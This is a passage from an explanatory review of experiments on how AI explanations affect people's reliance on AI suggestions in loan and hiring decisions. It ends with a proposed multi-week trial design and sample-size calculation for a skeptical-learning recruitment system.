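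Participants were right 65.5% of the time before seeing the AI's suggestion and 72.3% after, but they would have reached 73% by copying the AI every time. These results combine people who saw explanations with people who saw none, so they don't show whether the explanations helped.

When the AI's answer differed from theirs, participants switched to it in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of the cases where it was wrong. They could tell good suggestions from bad ones only to some extent.

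Many participants hardly read the explanations. They spent less than five seconds on the suggestion in 45% of cases. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of those who saw it didn't follow it. That test was too harsh, because the AI's suggestion matched the first choice of everyone who took the test, so they had no reason to look further. Across the study, participants spent only about half as long on suggestions that agreed with their own choice as on those that didn't. This is encouraging for a system like Frank, which offers explanations only when u and m differ, because people then have the most reason to read them.

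All the explanations in the study showed how much each fact had counted, but in different formats. Compared with no explanation, highlighting in the table had no clear effect on switching, a bar chart multiplied the odds of switching by about 5, and a written text multiplied them by 6.5. These estimates are very uncertain, with a plausible range of about 2 to 22 for the text. A more basic problem is that the AI changed along with the format, which may explain some of the apparent effect. Participants in the first round saw either highlighting or no explanation, with AI suggestions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Those in the second round saw the chart or the text, with suggestions from a real, deliberately weakened model.

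Among people with no previous experience of AI, those who read a text switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. The text persuaded them but hardly helped them tell when the AI was right, as in the example of the 100 applicants. For people who had used AI before, the figures were 51% and 37%. The whole analysis was exploratory, because Spillner and colleagues had planned to answer other questions and changed their plan when they saw how little attention people had paid.

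Spillner and colleagues review earlier experiments which suggest that asking people to decide first makes them less likely to agree with an AI and reduces over-reliance. But participants in the 2025 study who spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it, and they may have held on to wrong answers as firmly as right ones.

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) tested a different order, in which people saw an explanation and had to work out which decision it supported. They learned something about nutrition from the explanation alone, but showed no such learning when a recommendation came with it. The simulated AI was always right, so the experiment can't show what people learn from a wrong explanation. This idea is hard to apply to skeptical learning when the choice is between Hire and Reject, because the recruiter can infer m as soon as the system objects. To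 prevent this, the system would also have to send explanations for some decisions it agrees with.

### Comparing examples, rules and counterfactuals

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared several forms of explanation on the same cases. Their 288 participants decided whether to approve loans, in six groups of about 48:

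1. no AI
2. the AI's prediction, its confidence and its stated accuracy
3. the same, with the three most similar past applications and the AI's label for each
4. the same, with a chart of how much each attribute counted
5. the same, with a decision rule and its precision and coverage
6. the same, with three invented applications that would get the other label

In the hiring system's terms, the third group saw nearest neighbours, which could be exemplars or counter-exemplars. The fifth group saw a local decision rule from a surrogate method, and the sixth saw invented counter-exemplars. No group saw an overview of the whole model. Each participant practised on eight loans with feedback and then decided on eight more without it.

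No form of explanation improved accuracy at the researchers' threshold of p < 0.01, which they chose because they were testing several hypotheses. The p-value was 0.035 for the chart and 0.015 for the counterfactuals. With eight decisions per person, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it gives system builders no firm reason to prefer one form of explanation to another.

According to the abstract, however, counterfactuals improved accuracy. This claim is based on additional tests, run after the main ones, that looked separately at the AI's right and wrong predictions. If the researchers coded the statistical model in the usual way, its coefficients suggest that counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of a correct decision when the AI was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right. That would be the kind of help a recruiter needs. But the AI was wrong about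 only three of the eight loans, so the result may depend on those three applications. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than the chart.

The AI's confidence had a much stronger effect than any explanation. High confidence multiplied the odds of agreeing with the AI by about 3.4 and made decisions feel easier. This is a little alarming because, for the loans selected in both the practice and main rounds, confident suggestions were right two times out of four and unconfident ones three times out of four. Participants followed confident suggestions more even after feedback had given them a reason not to. Confidence already helps determine when Frank objects, through its score, so a designer who also displays confidence on the screen should expect it to influence users more than the explanations beside it.

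In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (2025), Cau and Spano later combined data from the loan study and a job-screening study, 242 people in total, to compare local explanations with what they call model-centric ones. When the AI was right, local explanations were associated with better decisions. According to the published coefficients, accuracy rose from about 49% to 59% when the AI's confidence was low and from 73% to 81% when it was high.

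The loan half of the data isn't evidence against overviews, because its "model-centric" explanations were rules for single cases and its "local" ones were charts of attributes. Only the job-screening half included summaries of the model's general behaviour. The same loan participants also appear in both papers, so the second paper doesn't independently confirm the first.

The same paper reports a test of whether explanations work differently for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, local explanations seemed to make people low in this trait copy it less and people high in it copy it more. The evidence is weak, with only 133 decisions and a p-value of 0.041. The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. In the text, people low in the trait copied the AI about 28% of the time with a model-centric explanation,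 but the coefficients imply about 81% for the job-screening task. The larger loan study found no difference in accuracy between people high and low in the trait, which leaves little evidence for choosing explanations by personality.

In the job-screening study, participants could request explanations, as Frank's users can. Cau and Spano report that over-reliance didn't differ significantly between explanation types.

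Older comparisons of explanation styles have conflicting results. Cau and Spano review a study of income predictions in which similar cases helped people follow correct predictions, while charts of attributes tended to increase over-reliance on wrong ones. They also review a study of stock trading in which people relied too much on the AI when it was confident but wrong, and did so more with similar cases than with charts or rules. The stock-trading result fits the bird and skin-lesion studies.

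*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis. On average, people did better with an AI and explanations than with no support, but explanations added little to the AI's suggestion alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference by itself, and studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. Even if the average effect of adding explanations is near zero, they could help in some tasks and do harm in others. A builder who adds explanations to a suggestion should therefore expect to have to show that they help.

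### A trial for a skeptical-learning system

None of these experiments followed people for months while a model learned from them. One that did would have to allow for changes in the users as well as in the model. A recruiter, for example, might read every explanation in the first week and none by the tenth, or slowly learn which ones deserve attention. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

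Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising decision-makers rather than individual decisions. Suppose a trial switched explanations on and off at random for each applicant. If a recruiter learned from an explanation on Monday that the model requires a pass, she would still remember it on Tuesday when the explanation was off. Her decisions without explanations would also benefit, so the trial would underestimate the effect of explanations.

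Their design has people start and stop receiving assistance at different times. It carries over to explanations if every group gets the model's suggestions throughout:

| Group | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Suggestion only | Suggestion only | Suggestion only |
| B | Explained | Explained | Explained |
| C | Suggestion only | Explained | Explained |
| D | Suggestion only | Suggestion only | Explained |
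| E | Explained | Suggestion only | Suggestion only |
| F | Explained | Explained | Suggestion only |

Imagine that in week 5 the groups make the right final decision on these shares of challenged applicants: 68% in A, 70% in B, 74% in C and 65% in E. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, which here would be:

| Effect | Comparison in week 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate: seeing explanations for the first time | C − A | +6 points |
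| Habituation: having had them all along instead of only now | B − C | −4 points |
| Global: having had them all along instead of never | B − A | +2 points |
| Skilling: losing them after regular use | E − A | −3 points |

The global effect is the sum of the first two. A one-day experiment would measure only the 6 points. It would miss that the benefit fades and that recruiters in group E now decide worse than those who never had explanations.

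The design assumes that the algorithm stays the same during the trial, but in skeptical learning it changes. If each recruiter trains her own model, people who accept more suggestions end up with different models from those who refuse them, and the researchers can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the models. They could instead give everyone the same series of models. The participants could take over from a fictional previous recruiter and study her decisions, and the researchers could train every version of the model in advance. In week 7, the company could announce that it no longer hires people with more than ten years of experience, and a refitted model could follow a week later. Groups C and E would change conditions before the new policy and groups D and F after it, so the trial would measure each effect under both policies. A second, smaller trial should let the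 models learn from the participants, because people may find their own past decisions more persuasive than a predecessor's.

The researchers also have to plant model errors. They can do this by flipping some labels in the training data until one leaf of the tree gives wrong suggestions, such as rejecting career changers who should be hired. The rule, the similar cases and the overview will then explain the bad suggestion as faithfully as any other. The researchers shouldn't write false suggestions by hand, because the explanations would then have nothing to do with the model. The files should be invented or long closed so that no real applicant suffers, and the researchers should tell participants about the errors afterwards.

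Measuring how often the recruiter accepts right suggestions also takes planning, because the system can make one only when her first decision is wrong. If she makes mistakes on 5% of her forty files a week, the system can make only two right suggestions in that time. The researchers can add files that people in a pilot study often got wrong. Spillner and colleagues used a pilot for a similar reason, and chose a task that people got right a little under 70% of the time.

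A rough calculation shows how many people the trial needs. Suppose recruiters accept 20% of wrong suggestions without explanations, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, each group needs about 135 wrong suggestions. But one person's decisions resemble each other, which makes them less informative than the same number from different people:

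inflation = 1 + (decisions per person − 1) × correlation between one person's decisions

With two planted errors a week for twelve weeks, each recruiter sees 24. If the correlation is 0.2, the inflation is 1 + 23 × 0.2 = 5.6, so a group needs about 756 wrong suggestions, or 32 people. Doubling the number of planted errors would reduce this only to 30 people, and it might make participants distrust all the suggestions. Comparisons within a single week use two errors per person and would need about 81 people per group. A team that can't recruit that many should run only groups A and B, though it then won't learn how the effect develops.

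At each challenge, the system should log u, m, y, the time taken and which parts of the explanation the recruiter opened. The analysis should still compare participants by assigned group, because those who choose to open explanations may be more careful anyway, as in the sparrow study. Every few weeks, participants should predict the model's label for some new applicants and decide again on a few files they have seen before, with the names changed.

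The system records u, the recruiter's first answer, before every challenge, so the researchers can compare the accuracy of y with that of u without recruiting a group that never sees suggestions. This works only if u doesn't become less accurate over time. A recruiter who expects the system to catch her mistakes may take less care over her first answer, and the improvement from u to y would then include corrections of mistakes that the system had caused. The researchers should therefore track the accuracy of u from week to week. If it falls, a group without challenges would be worth the expense.

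The system could isolate the explanation's effect within a single decision by showing m first, asking for an answer, then showing the explanation and asking again. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* uses such a staged procedure. It needs fewer participants but gives the recruiter another answer to defend, so it suits a pilot study better than the main trial.

Before the first session, the researchers should write down which comparison will settle whether explanations improve decisions and which result would count against them. One simple criterion, based on the example of the 100 applicants, is for the builder to remove explanations from the challenge screen if they lead recruiters to accept at least as many additional wrong suggestions as additional right ones, however much the recruiters like the explanations.
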